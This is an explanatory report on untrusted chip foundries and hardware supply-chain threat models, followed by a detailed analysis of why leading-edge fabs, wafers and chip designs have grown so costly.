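# The rising cost of leading-edge chip factories and the outsourcing of chips to untrusted foundries

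## What is an untrusted foundry?

A foundry is a company that makes computer chips to other companies' designs. Hardware-security researchers call a foundry untrusted when the buyer cannot verify what happened to a design inside the factory, and they usually attribute the problem to cost. *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin et al., 2019) states that the "extreme cost" of a modern chip factory, or fab, forces most chip companies, "and even nation states", to become fabless, meaning they design chips and pay someone else to make them. At the time, only Intel, Samsung and TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) could make 10 nm and 7 nm chips. Anyone else who wanted such chips had to trust these manufacturers and their partners not to alter the design during production.

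TSMC, Intel and Samsung are still the firms making the most advanced chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*, all three began mass production of 2 nm-class chips in 2025, though Intel did so on development lines in Oregon and not yet in its production fab in Arizona.

The 2019 claim combines an economic point, that fabs cost too much for most companies and states to own, with a security point, that whoever does not own the fab must trust the chip without checking it. But a government that cannot afford a fab might still have some way to check the chips it buys, and a government with its own fab would still have to find out what its employees did there. Following one chip through production and noting who holds what at each step helps show how much trust the arrangement requires.

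### From code to chip

To design a new processor, a company's engineers first describe the circuit's behavior in a hardware description language such as Verilog or VHDL. The text looks like a computer program, but it describes signals moving through a circuit. Design software then converts the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) compares this conversion to compiling software.

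The foundry is already involved by this stage. The gates in a netlist are standard cells, small ready-drawn circuits that each do one simple job, such as inverting a signal. *LIB-TRAP* (2026) notes that foundries supply the cell libraries, along with a process design kit, the set of files that design software uses to determine what a given production process can make. The first handover is therefore from the foundry to the designer. TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists around 4,000 design kits, more than 58,000 technology files and some 93,000 cell libraries and other reusable circuit blocks. Each kit belongs to a particular node, meaning a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes have names such as 3 nm or 2 nm, but the number no longer measures any one feature on the chip. Because every manufacturer's process is different and secret, a company that has designed for one foundry's node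 cannot send the same drawings to another.

The third step is layout. Software sets the outer dimensions of the chip, puts a ring of input and output pads around the edge, and draws a fine grid over the area inside. It places each cell on the grid and then routes wires between the cells through layers of metal stacked above them. The cells usually fill only 60 to 80 per cent of the grid, since the wires need room. The designer sends the foundry the finished layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, normally in the GDSII file format. The layout has none of the original code and no explanation of what the circuit is for, but it includes every shape on the chip because the foundry needs them all to print it.

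In the fourth step, fabrication, the foundry or a partner turns the layout into a set of masks. A mask is a patterned plate through which the fab prints one layer of the layout on a wafer, a thin silicon disc about 30 centimetres across in a modern fab. The fab builds up the circuit layer by layer until the wafer carries many copies of the same chip. The usual turnaround is about three months, according to Trippel and colleagues.

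The foundry sends back a wafer of finished chips, or dies, and some data about it. TSMC's customers, for instance, can use an online portal to follow production and see yields and the results of wafer acceptance tests. These records are useful, but the foundry produces them, so a buyer who doubts the foundry must also decide how far to trust them. Trippel and colleagues describe the silicon itself as "a literal black box". The buyer can switch it on and measure what it does, but reading the circuit back out to compare it with the layout is harder.

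The last stage is packaging and test, which involves cutting the wafer into dies, checking that they work and mounting the good ones in packages. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Making Semiconductors Brochure* (2018), written for newcomers to the industry, lists this as a separate stage after manufacturing. The two stages are now less distinct at the leading edge. TSMC now counts packaging, testing and mask-making as part of the foundry business, and sells packaging that joins several processors and stacks of memory into one product. A customer who buys the full service may receive nothing physical between sending off the layout and getting the packaged part.

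All this applies to application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for one use or customer. A buyer can avoid much of the process by choosing a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a standard chip whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture. The foundry then works from the FPGA vendor's layout and doesn't need to see the buyer's circuit. But it could still tamper with the FPGA, and the buyer has little control over how or where the vendor has it made.

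Governments mostly buy off-the-shelf commercial chips. At the direction of Congress, the US Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, assembled 27 experts from government, industry and universities to review how the Department of Defense gains assurance about its chips. The resulting report, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023), states that the vast majority of chips in the department's systems are off-the-shelf commercial parts. The department has custom chips designed only as a last resort. Discussions of untrusted foundries mostly concern those custom chips, where the buyer owns the design and can compare the product with its layout.

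### What there is to trust

Coleman's panel divided the trust a buyer wants from a foundry into confidentiality, integrity and availability, three properties from computer security. It put access above them as a more basic requirement.

Confidentiality means keeping the information and intellectual property in a chip from unauthorized people. The foundry needs the layout to make the chip, but it could also misuse the file. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes two ways: the foundry could make extra chips and sell them on the black market, or it could extract the netlist from the layout and learn how the design works. Neither requires changing the chips the buyer receives, so even careful inspection of those chips would not reveal the misuse.

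A chip has integrity if it works as its designers intended and has no known vulnerabilities, whether deliberate or accidental. For example, a processor would lack integrity if it contained a hardware Trojan (a hidden, malicious change to the circuit) that let an ordinary program take control of the whole machine.

The panel uses "availability" to mean that a chip the buyer already has works when the system needs it. A guidance chip that passed every test on the ground but shut down in flight would lack availability. The term can be confused with supply, which the panel calls "access", meaning the ability to obtain parts on time and at reasonable cost.

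The panel's example of an access problem is a chip for military GPS receivers. The programme needed a manufacturing technology that no accredited or export-control-compliant source could offer. Department policy required an accredited source for custom chips, and officials turned down requests for an exception. The programme had to make the case that it could manage the risks of a commercial foundry by other means, and opening that route took more than two years. The obstacle was a rule meant to secure trust, not tampering or a stolen design. This suggests that the panel ranked access above the other properties because a buyer with strict enough requirements for confidentiality and integrity may find no supplier able to make the part.

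The US Department of Defense's Instruction 5200.50, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), defines trusted microelectronics as those that the department "can trust to function as intended and that are free of exploitable vulnerabilities". The definition excludes both deliberate and accidental vulnerabilities, whenever in the system's life they were introduced.

This is mainly a definition of integrity. A chip whose design had leaked to a competitor could still meet it, because the instruction covers the protection of sensitive information separately. It also has a separate term for supply, "assured access", which means that the department is guaranteed parts in the volumes and with the performance it needs. The wording on integrity is stricter than the panel's, which asked for freedom from *known* vulnerabilities. The instruction requires freedom from exploitable ones, known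 or not. No buyer could confirm that a modern processor literally meets this requirement, since, as Trippel and colleagues note, exhaustive testing is infeasible even for a moderately complex chip. In practice, somebody has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

### Trusted by whom

An untrusted foundry is one that a buyer has not been able to verify, so the same foundry can be trusted for one customer and untrusted for another. The term does not imply that the foundry has done anything wrong.

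TSMC, which made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, describes itself as "the trusted foundry for its customers". It bases this description on a commitment it made in 1987 never to compete with them, and it designs and sells no chips under its own name. It also restricts each customer's engineering and production data to authorised staff. This is substantial reassurance for a fabless company that mainly fears a rival getting hold of its design, and TSMC's business would suffer badly if it broke its word. A defence ministry has other fears, for example that a foreign intelligence service might recruit an engineer or that a foreign government might put pressure on the company, and a promise not to compete does not address these. Jurisdiction also matters, and *LIB-TRAP* observes that most external foundries are in a different jurisdiction from the firm that designed the chip.

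The US military has also used "trusted" to mean officially accredited. The glossary to Coleman's review defines the word only as "Accredited by DMEA", the Defense Microelectronics Activity, which approves suppliers to handle defence chips. In August 2023 there was no plan to accredit any process more advanced than 12 nm, so no leading-edge fab was trusted in this sense, even in the United States. Accreditation also did not establish that a supplier's chips were safe from sabotage. The panel found that the accredited route focused on keeping secrets, and that it "assumes but does not verify" that good commercial practice protects the chip from alteration.

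### The attacker in the research literature

Researchers define an untrusted foundry through a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is and what the attacker can do. In the standard model, every step except fabrication is trusted. The buyer's own side writes the code, converts it to gates and draws the layout without interference, and a trusted party tests the finished chips. Trippel and colleagues treat everything the foundry does as suspect, including any work it subcontracts. They also assume that the attacker is someone at the foundry or one of its partners who has the entire layout.

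The attacker still faces constraints. Enlarging the chip would reveal the attack, and so would a change that violated the manufacturing rules or showed up in known tests. The attacker also has little time, because the customer expects the wafers on schedule. With unlimited time, an attacker could reconstruct the design from the layout, add a malicious circuit and run the whole design process again to get a clean new layout. Trippel and colleagues exclude this possibility, arguing that fabrication contracts do not allow enough time for it. That assumption seems reasonable for now, but better design tools would weaken it by speeding up the work.

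The attacker can be someone other than the foundry as a company. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) includes a single employee with access to the files, an outsider who intercepts the layout on its way to the foundry, and an intruder who breaks into the foundry's storage or submission portal. Under this model, an honest manufacturer with a badly protected server would count as an untrusted foundry.

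A fully malicious foundry has almost arbitrary control over the silicon, and Dorschel and colleagues see no practical defence against an essentially unrestricted attacker. They therefore consider only an attacker who swaps one standard cell for another from the same library. In 2019, Trippel and colleagues considered only attackers who add circuitry, because they knew of no substitution that was both stealthy and controllable. A defence that works in one of these models may fail in the other, so any claim that a technique "defeats" an untrusted foundry depends on what the researchers assumed the foundry could do.

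Assuming that everyone else is honest is also a simplification. Dorschel and colleagues explicitly exclude disloyal employees at the design company, subverted design software and malicious circuit blocks from outside suppliers. Other researchers prefer a "zero-trust" model, which *CIPHR* (2026) describes as one where any party in the supply chain, from design to distribution, could be compromised.

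Official opinion about the weakest part of the chip supply chain has also changed. Trippel and colleagues report that in 2005 the US government identified the untrusted foundry as the most significant weakness. In 2023, Coleman's panel concluded that, for state-of-the-art chips, mask and wafer fabrication were the least vulnerable steps, and that design, packaging and test were among the most exposed. The standard model, however, does not rank the steps by danger. Trippel and colleagues say they adopted it because cost forces most companies to outsource fabrication, so buyers have less choice about giving up that step than any other.

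## Why does a leading-edge fab cost tens of billions of dollars?

Most of the money goes on machines. A wafer goes through hundreds of processing steps, and each new node adds steps and makes some of the old ones harder. The consultancy IBS estimates that a 2 nm fab that can start 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $28 billion (Morphy, *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*), compared with about $20 billion for a 3 nm fab of the same size.

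Estimates of a fab's cost normally cover the land, the building, the cleanroom and the tools. They leave out the research needed to develop the manufacturing process, which the manufacturer has to fund years before it sells any wafers.

### Land, building and cleanroom

Land is a small part of a fab's cost, and governments often reduce its price. The consultancy BCG, which modelled a hypothetical fab opening in 2026, notes that Taiwan offers chipmakers relatively low-cost land, water and electricity in its science parks.

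The building is more demanding. At its centre is the cleanroom, a hall where filtered air protects the wafers from dust. A service level below it holds the pumps, gases and power supplies that the tools need. Some tools are so heavy and use so much energy that the building must be designed for them from the start. A company that wants the option of using such machines might fit out 10 to 25 per cent of the fab for them, according to BCG, which can mean reinforcing the structure with steel trusses. In some regions the building also needs extra isolation from earth tremors, which can disrupt wafer processing.

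Each node makes the building bigger, because it has to house more tools. Construction has also become dearer. BCG found that US construction prices had risen by 6 per cent a year since 2021 and the cost of materials by 25 per cent a year. It expected fab construction to stay more expensive than general inflation would suggest, since the United States and parts of Europe had built few fabs for years and few contractors there still knew how. (Building in the United States has further costs of its own, which matter for the question of domestic fabs.)

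### More layers and more machines

For each patterned layer of a chip, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, prints the pattern through a mask, and then etches material away or deposits more. BCG reports that the number of mask layers has historically grown by 5 to 15 per cent from one major node to the next.

A machine can process only so many wafers an hour, so a process with 10 per cent more layers needs roughly 10 per cent more machine time to produce the same number of wafers. At BCG's growth rates, the number of layers rises by between 28 and 101 per cent over five nodes. At the upper end, a fab would need about twice as many machines as one from five nodes earlier for the same output, and they would cost about twice as much in total even if machine prices had not risen.

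Chipmaking machines get more expensive as features shrink, partly because the pattern in each layer has to line up with the one beneath it, and smaller features leave less room for error. *Clash of the Foundries* (Patel and Koch, 2024) estimates that the tools for one alignment-critical layer in a very large fab can cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What an EUV scanner costs

The most expensive single tool is the scanner that prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes it. The standard version can print details about 13 nm across. A newer version gets down to about 8 nm by collecting light over a wider range of angles (a higher numerical aperture, or "high-NA"). LaPedus's *Foundryecosystem Report* gives starting prices of $180 million for a standard machine and $400 million for a high-NA one. heise online's *Lithography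 systems* (2026) lists them at €170–200 million and about €350 million.

ASML's accounts suggest that the standard machine now sells for more than that. ASML's *Financial performance*, an extract from its 2025 annual report, lists sales of 44 standard and four high-NA machines that year, up from 42 and two in 2024. Revenue from high-NA machines rose by €0.7 billion on two extra sales, which is consistent with a price of about €350 million each. Tom's Hardware puts all EUV system sales for 2025 at €11.6 billion. Subtracting four high-NA machines at €350 million each leaves €10.2 billion for the other 44, or about €232 million each. The same calculation for 2024, when EUV made up 38 per cent of ASML's system revenue, gives about €180 million.

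That is a rise of nearly 30 per cent in a year, but the buyers also got a faster machine. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML's management explains that most of the standard machines it sold in 2025 were a new model that processes 220 wafers an hour, up from 160, and that the price rose to match. Throughput rose by 37.5 per cent, more than the price, so the cost of printing a layer probably fell slightly. This may not last, as ASML now sees room to raise prices despite resistance from TSMC, its largest customer, according to *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026).

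A good part of the $8 billion cost gap between a 3 nm and a 2 nm fab must come from equipment other than EUV scanners, although IBS attributes the whole gap to extra scanners. At the average price for 2025, $8 billion buys about 29 standard scanners. One scanner running day and night at its rated speed could make about 158,000 exposures a month, enough to print three layers on each of 50,000 wafers. Even at half that speed, 29 scanners could add more than 40 EUV layers to each of those wafers, far more than any new node needs to add.

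High-NA machines do not explain the cost either, at least for TSMC, which makes its 2 nm chips with standard EUV. BCG had expected them to be one of the main reasons a fab opening in 2026 would cost more. LaPedus gives some likely reasons why TSMC does not use them. They are expensive, and they expose only half as large an area at a time as standard EUV machines, so a big AI chip would need two masks and a difficult join between the two images. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, the company plans to start using high-NA machines in 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production.

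### New transistors and a second side to the wafer

A transistor is a switch in which a gate controls the current through a channel. For about a decade, leading-edge chips used channels shaped like upright fins, with the gate wrapped over three sides. Fins have stopped scaling, so at 2 nm manufacturers are moving to thin horizontal sheets with the gate around all four sides, a structure called gate-all-around.

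The second change is to the wiring. Chips have traditionally had all their wires on top of the transistors, where power and signal wires compete for space. In a 3 nm chip, power has to come down through more than 15 metal layers. Manufacturers are starting to put the power wiring on the back of the wafer instead. To do this, the fab finishes the front, flips the wafer, bonds it to a second wafer for support, grinds it thin and then patterns the back. Bonding distorts the wafer slightly, which makes it harder to line up the back with the front.

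How much harder this is depends on the design. Patel and Koch explain that Intel runs a tall connection from beside each transistor down into the silicon, and the back only has to align with it to within about 10 nm, which older and cheaper scanners can achieve. TSMC and Samsung have chosen to contact the transistor directly from below, which saves more space but requires the error to stay under about 5 nm. Patel and Koch expect backside power to add up to 20 per cent to the number of layers, more than BCG's range for a whole node.

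New structures also make old tools less useful. A manufacturer moving to a new node normally keeps much of its equipment. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, puts the share at 60 to 70 per cent for the last major transition. He argues that this share is collapsing at the newest nodes because gate-all-around transistors and backside power make much of the installed equipment obsolete. TSMC's account of its own fabs is at least consistent with this. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company was converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work and shifting capacity among its 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes, but he did not include 2 nm in that list.

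### The research behind a node

A company could buy all these machines and still not know how to make a 2 nm chip. It would have to work out the sequence of steps and the settings for each, and then find out why most of the early chips fail. Wei said that a node such as A14, TSMC's planned successor to its 2 nm generation, now takes five to seven years to develop, build capacity for and bring to full production.

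TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had spent $167 billion on capital investment and $30 billion on research and development over the previous five years. That is about 18 cents of research for every dollar of capital investment. The ratio is low because TSMC uses the same research in many fabs. A newcomer with a single fab would have to recover the whole cost of its research from that fab, or license another company's process. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up with heavy government backing, has licensed a 2 nm process from IBM, but IBM had never used it for high-volume production, and Rapidus still has to make it work at scale.

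### Does the cost double every four years?

There is an old rule of thumb about all this. Rock's law, which takes its name from the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a fab doubles about every four years. Some people call it Moore's second law, after Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder better known for observing that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. As a formula:

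C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/4)

Here C₀ is the starting cost and t is the number of years since the start. The fourth root of two is about 1.19, so under this law the cost grows by about 19 per cent a year.

A common starting point is the $14 billion quoted for a new Samsung plant in 2015. The formula doubles the cost every four years, which gives 14 × 2^(11/4), or about $94 billion, after 11 years. IBS's estimate for a 2 nm fab is $28 billion, less than a third of that. This is twice the 2015 figure, so on these numbers the cost took 11 years to double and grew by about 6.5 per cent a year. Estimates for the 3 nm generation were already well below the formula. Around 2019 they put a fab at $15–20 billion, while the formula gives $47 billion for late 2022, when TSMC began making 3 nm chips in volume.

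Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX plan to build a giant fab called Terafab in Texas with Intel. LaPedus cites a SpaceX filing that puts the cost of the first phases at $55 billion and of the whole project, if they build all of it, at $119 billion. He uses these figures to correct people who think a leading-edge fab costs $20 billion. The full project would cost well over what Rock predicted, but the first phases alone would cost less.

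### Dollars per monthly wafer

This test is flawed because "a fab" can mean factories of very different sizes. A company can put up one building or four on the same site, and install the tools all at once or over ten years. Patel and Koch say that TSMC typically installs capacity for more than 100,000 wafers a month in the first few years of a node, while Rapidus plans for 25,000. If each company called that capacity one fab and paid the same for each machine, TSMC's fab would cost at least four times as much.

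Dividing a fab's cost by the number of wafers it can start each month removes most of this problem, and the table does this for each estimate that includes a capacity. The figures for 1 nm and for TSMC's existing 5 and 3 nm fabs come from Shen Jong-chin, then Taiwan's vice premier, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Racing to 1nm, Investing $32 Billion for Fab*.

| Fab | Estimated cost | Wafers a month | Cost per monthly wafer | Source |
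|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | $16 billion | 50,000 | $320,000 | Bajarin |
| 3 nm | $20 billion | 50,000 | $400,000 | IBS, in Morphy |
| 2 nm | $28 billion | 50,000 | $560,000 | IBS, in Morphy |
| 2 nm and A16 | $28–30 billion | 50,000 | $560,000–600,000 | Bajarin |
| TSMC, 5 nm and 3 nm | About $20 billion | Not given | Unknown | Shen, in Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC, 1 nm | $32 billion | Not given | Unknown | Shen, in Tom's Hardware |
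| Terafab, first phases | $55 billion | Not given | Unknown | LaPedus |
| Terafab, all phases | $119 billion | Not given | Unknown | LaPedus |

Terafab's cost doesn't look strange when capacity is taken into account. At IBS's rate of $560,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, $55 billion would pay for about 98,000 wafers a month, which is close to what TSMC typically installs for a node, and $119 billion would pay for a little over 210,000. The totals don't show whether Terafab will cost more than other fabs for the same capacity.

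The table rows that list a capacity do show costs rising. TSMC began making 5 nm chips in volume in 2020 and 2 nm chips at the end of 2025. By Bajarin's figures, the cost of a fab with the same monthly output rose by 75 to 88 per cent over those five and a half years, or 11 to 12 per cent a year. At that pace, the cost doubles every six or seven years. Under Rock's law, it would have risen from $16 billion to more than $40 billion in the same time.

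These are outsiders' estimates, and the two for 2 nm may not be independent of each other. TSMC does not publish its own figure, but in January 2026 Huang said that the cost of building capacity for 1,000 wafers a month was "substantially higher" at 2 nm than at 3 nm, and that it would be higher still at A14. He attributed the increases to more expensive tools and more complex processes.

BCG's estimate of $35–43 billion for its 2026 fab is the total cost of owning it for ten years, including materials, power, maintenance and staff, so it does not belong in these comparisons, though it often appears in them.

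### What TSMC spends

TSMC's capital spending was $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it set a budget of $52–56 billion for the year, and in July it raised this to $60–64 billion. In October it raised its sales forecast again but kept the July budget, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 the company spent $15.7 billion, more than the price of Samsung's 2015 plant.

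TSMC expects to spend 70 to 80 per cent of its 2026 budget on advanced processes, about 10 per cent on specialty technologies, and the rest on packaging, testing, mask-making and other things. The advanced share is about $42 billion to $51 billion. If TSMC spent all of that on 2 nm fabs at IBS's rate, it would add capacity for 75,000 to 91,000 wafers a month. In practice, some of the money goes on 3 nm fabs and some on buildings that will not have tools for years.

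The rise in TSMC's capital spending from $29.8 billion to over $60 billion in two years probably reflects growth in volume more than a return of Rock's law. TSMC's revenue rose 35.9 per cent to $122 billion in 2025, and the company expects a further 44 per cent in 2026, so capital spending stays at about a third of revenue, or slightly more, in all three years. TSMC is building more fabs at once because its customers want more AI chips. Each unit of capacity also costs more than it used to, but we can't tell from total spending how much of the rise is due to each effect.

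The total could rise again in 2027. According to 张, analysts forecast $75 billion on average, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion, though TSMC said in October that it was too early to give figures beyond 2026.

### Wafers, transistors and the end of cheaper chips

The cost of a fab, the price of a wafer and the cost of a transistor are connected, but people who write about the rising cost of chips tend not to distinguish them. For decades, fabs and wafers got more expensive while each transistor got cheaper, because every node fitted so many more transistors on a wafer.

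If the owner of IBS's 2 nm fab spreads its cost over five years at full output, the fab adds about $9,300 to the cost of each wafer. For Bajarin's 5 nm fab, the figure is about $5,300. Materials, power and wages are extra. An owner with idle capacity has to spread the same fab cost over fewer wafers, which is a large part of why most companies gave up owning fabs.

The price of a wafer includes TSMC's profit as well as the cost of making it. IBS forecast that TSMC would charge $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, but it made the forecast before production started, and TSMC negotiates its prices privately. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of production, was 67.7 per cent. At that margin, a $30,000 wafer would cost about $9,700 to make. The actual cost of a 2 nm wafer must be a larger share of its price, since TSMC expects the new node to lower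 its overall margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year.

To get from wafer to transistor, one divides the cost of the wafer by the number of transistors on all its working chips:

cost per transistor = cost of wafer ÷ (working chips per wafer × transistors per chip)

A more expensive wafer can still make each transistor cheaper if the number of usable transistors on it grows faster than its cost. IBS expected 2 nm chips to cost about 50 per cent more than 3 nm ones. If the price of a wafer rises by that much, it must hold 50 per cent more usable transistors to keep the cost of each one the same. Increases that large have become rare. TSMC promises close to 20 per cent higher density for A14 than for its 2 nm node, and describes this as a full-node step. If an A14 wafer costs over 20 per cent more to make, each transistor will cost more too, unless a larger share of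 the chips work.

Every processor contains a lot of fast on-chip memory, called SRAM, and Patel and Koch report that its basic cell has hardly shrunk since the 5 nm node. A designer who moves a chip to a newer node therefore pays the higher wafer price for the whole chip but fits little more memory in the same area.

Bajarin claims that the cost per transistor has stopped falling and is now rising. His model puts the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip at about $5.40 on TSMC's 5 nm node and about $11 on A16, its first node with backside power. He says the A16 figure could be anywhere from the high single digits to the low teens, but he is more confident in the upward trend. By his account, the cost was roughly flat over several earlier nodes and began to rise at 2 nm.

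This estimate calls for caution because the model is proprietary and outsiders cannot check it. The model also covers large chips, and defects ruin a larger share of these because a wafer holds fewer of them and one flaw can spoil a whole chip. The share lost would be lower for small phone processors made on the same wafer. A foundry also wastes fewer chips as it learns a process. TSMC's 3 nm node, for example, was due to reach the company's average margin only in 2026, more than three years after production began. Comparing a mature 5 nm process with a brand-new A16 would therefore exaggerate the rise.

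Bajarin also seems to mix up cost and price in the model. He calls his figure a cost of manufacture but tests it against variations in wafer pricing, which includes the foundry's margin. TSMC's gross margin was 56.1 per cent in 2024, so something that cost it a dollar to make sold for an average of $2.28. At the margin of mid-2026, it would sell for $3.10. That increase in margin alone adds 36 per cent to what a customer pays per transistor, with no change in the factory. The distinction matters little to a chip designer but a great deal to anyone asking whether the technology itself has stopped getting cheaper.

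Open disagreement is hard to find, probably because only the foundries have the real numbers and they don't want to publish them. Intel comes closest. It says its form of backside power reduces cost because moving the power lines to the back lets it space the finest wires on the front further apart and print them more cheaply. The claimed saving applies to only one part of the process, so it does not show that a finished Intel wafer costs less per transistor than the previous generation did.

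There is strong evidence that capacity costs more per wafer, and TSMC has confirmed it. The evidence that transistors have stopped getting cheaper is reasonably good for large AI chips and weaker for everything else. Customers behave as if some of this were true. LaPedus cites the research firm TrendForce's finding that, by May 2026, makers of high-end phone and PC processors had not yet moved to 2 nm in large numbers and AI chips had only just reached 3 nm.

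## Why do most chip companies no longer make their own chips?

A fab costs its owner nearly as much when it is half empty as when it is full. Few chip designers sell enough chips to fill a modern fab, so most buy capacity in one that also serves other companies.

### The cost of an empty fab

The owner recovers the price of a fab from the wafers it makes over several years, which accountants call depreciation. The capital cost of each wafer is:

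capital cost per wafer = cost of fab ÷ (years of depreciation × yearly capacity × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a fab's capacity that is in use. IBS's $28 billion fab can start 600,000 wafers a year. Spread over five years of production, its cost is about $9,300 a wafer at full utilisation and about $18,700 at half. These figures exclude materials, labour and research.

Rapidus plans to charge around $20,000 for a 2 nm-class wafer, according to Shilov (2026) in *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC*. A fab with IBS's costs that sold at this price and ran at half capacity would have about $1,300 a wafer left after capital costs to cover everything else. Below 47 per cent utilisation, the price would not cover the capital costs.

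A designer that wanted such a fab for itself would need enormous sales. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* estimates that one wafer could hold 586 phone processors about the size of Apple's A17 Pro, and that 85 per cent of them might work. At that rate, the fab would produce about 300 million working processors a year.

A smaller fab would be easier to fill, but its owner would still have to develop or license a process. TSMC spent NT$246 billion, or about $7.9 billion, on research and development in 2025. The same spending, spread over 600,000 wafers a year, would add about $13,000 to the cost of each wafer, more than the fab adds at full load. TSMC's budget covers several nodes as well as packaging, so a company with one node could probably spend less.

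Shutting the line when orders are short saves little, because most of the money has already been spent on machines, which lose value as newer nodes arrive whether or not anyone uses them. According to Trippel and colleagues, operators also cannot readily stop and restart many fabrication processes, so they have to keep a line of about 40,000 wafers a month running continually.

Higher factory utilisation raises profit margins. TSMC's gross margin rose by 2.8 percentage points in the last quarter of 2025, to 62.3 per cent. Focus Taiwan reports that the company credited higher utilisation, cost controls and a favourable exchange rate.

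### Why sharing a fab is cheaper

Suppose ten companies each need an average of 5,000 wafers a month, with a standard deviation of 2,000. If each builds its own small fab with room for 7,000 wafers a month, that fab will be about 70 per cent full on average, and capital will cost about $13,300 a wafer at IBS's rate.

If the companies' swings in demand are independent, one company's good month will often coincide with another's bad one. The combined demand of 50,000 wafers then swings by only about 6,300, which is 2,000 times the square root of ten. A shared fab with capacity for 56,300 wafers gives the same margin of safety, runs about 88 per cent full and lowers the capital cost to about $10,600 a wafer. The benefit shrinks when everyone's demand moves together, as in an industry-wide slump or the present rush for AI chips.

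A foundry can also keep a fab busy for longer. When the makers of phone processors move to the next node, it can sell the old capacity to companies whose products don't need the newest transistors. By then the foundry may have recovered the cost of its machines. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Legacy Process Nodes Going Strong* says companies with paid-off equipment, some of it more than 20 years old, are "literally printing money". A company that makes only its own chips has no use for an old fab if all its products move to the new node.

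TSMC has plenty of customer demand to pool. By July 2026, customers had submitted four times as many finished designs for its 2 nm node as they had for its 3 nm node at the same stage (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*).

### What each design costs

Outsourcing spares a company the cost of a fab, but each new chip still has fixed costs, mainly for design work and masks. The design costs in the table are IBS estimates, reported in ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* and, for 2 nm, in Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. The mask prices come from SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) for older nodes and from Rojas's *A single stack of glass plates for one advanced chip design* (2026) for 3 nm.

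| Node | Design cost, by IBS's estimate | Price of a set of masks |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | About $40 million | Over $1 million |
| 7 nm | $217 million | Over $10 million |
| 5 nm | $416 million | Not given |
| 3 nm | Up to $590 million | $20–30 million |
| 2 nm | $725 million | Not given |

The design figures are probably too high for most chips. ETNews describes IBS's estimates as maximums, and IBS has cut them sharply before. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* shows that IBS's estimate for a 16/14 nm chip fell from about $310 million in its 2014 chart to $106 million in its 2018 chart. SemiAnalysis worked with several start-ups that developed chips on TSMC's 7 nm node for $50–75 million each, including software and the first production run, which is between a quarter and a third of IBS's figure.

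Part of the difference is that nobody designs a modern chip from scratch. Companies reuse circuit blocks from earlier products or license them from suppliers, and many AI chips consist largely of one simple unit copied many times. Software accounts for $314 million of the 2 nm estimate, and a company that can use existing programs avoids much of that. Another $154 million is for verification, or checking that the design does what its engineers intended. Semiconductor Engineering still considers the headline numbers the right order of magnitude for the largest leading-edge designs.

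Mask prices are also uncertain. Rojas, whose figures come partly from vendors, says a 3 nm chip needs 60 to 100 masks and an EUV mask costs $300,000–500,000. The total of $20–30 million implies an average of around $300,000 per mask, although many layers don't use EUV. SemiAnalysis had expected a 3 nm set to cost about $40 million.

Mistakes raise the cost further. If engineers find a fault after the first wafers come back, they need at least some new masks and must wait a few months for another run. By mid-2022 Intel had made 12 versions of a server processor called Sapphire Rapids without having one ready to ship in volume. Intel is large enough to afford that many revisions, but they might bankrupt a start-up.

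A company that sells few chips must spread these costs over few wafers. A $30 million set of masks adds $30,000 to the cost of each wafer if the company orders 1,000 wafers, but only $300 if it orders 100,000. For comparison, IBS forecast a price of about $30,000 for a whole 2 nm wafer. SemiAnalysis argued in 2022 that transistors were still getting cheaper at 5 nm and 3 nm, but only for customers that ordered large volumes.

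Companies with their own fabs also pay for design and masks, so these costs are not a reason to outsource. But they can make a leading-edge chip too expensive for some buyers, such as a defence ministry that wants only a few thousand parts.

### Several designs on one wafer

Small customers can split the cost of masks by sharing a wafer. In 1981, the US defence research agency DARPA started a service for this called MOSIS (Metal Oxide Semiconductor Implementation Service). MOSIS placed several projects on a single wafer so they could share the tooling and the cost of production (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*).

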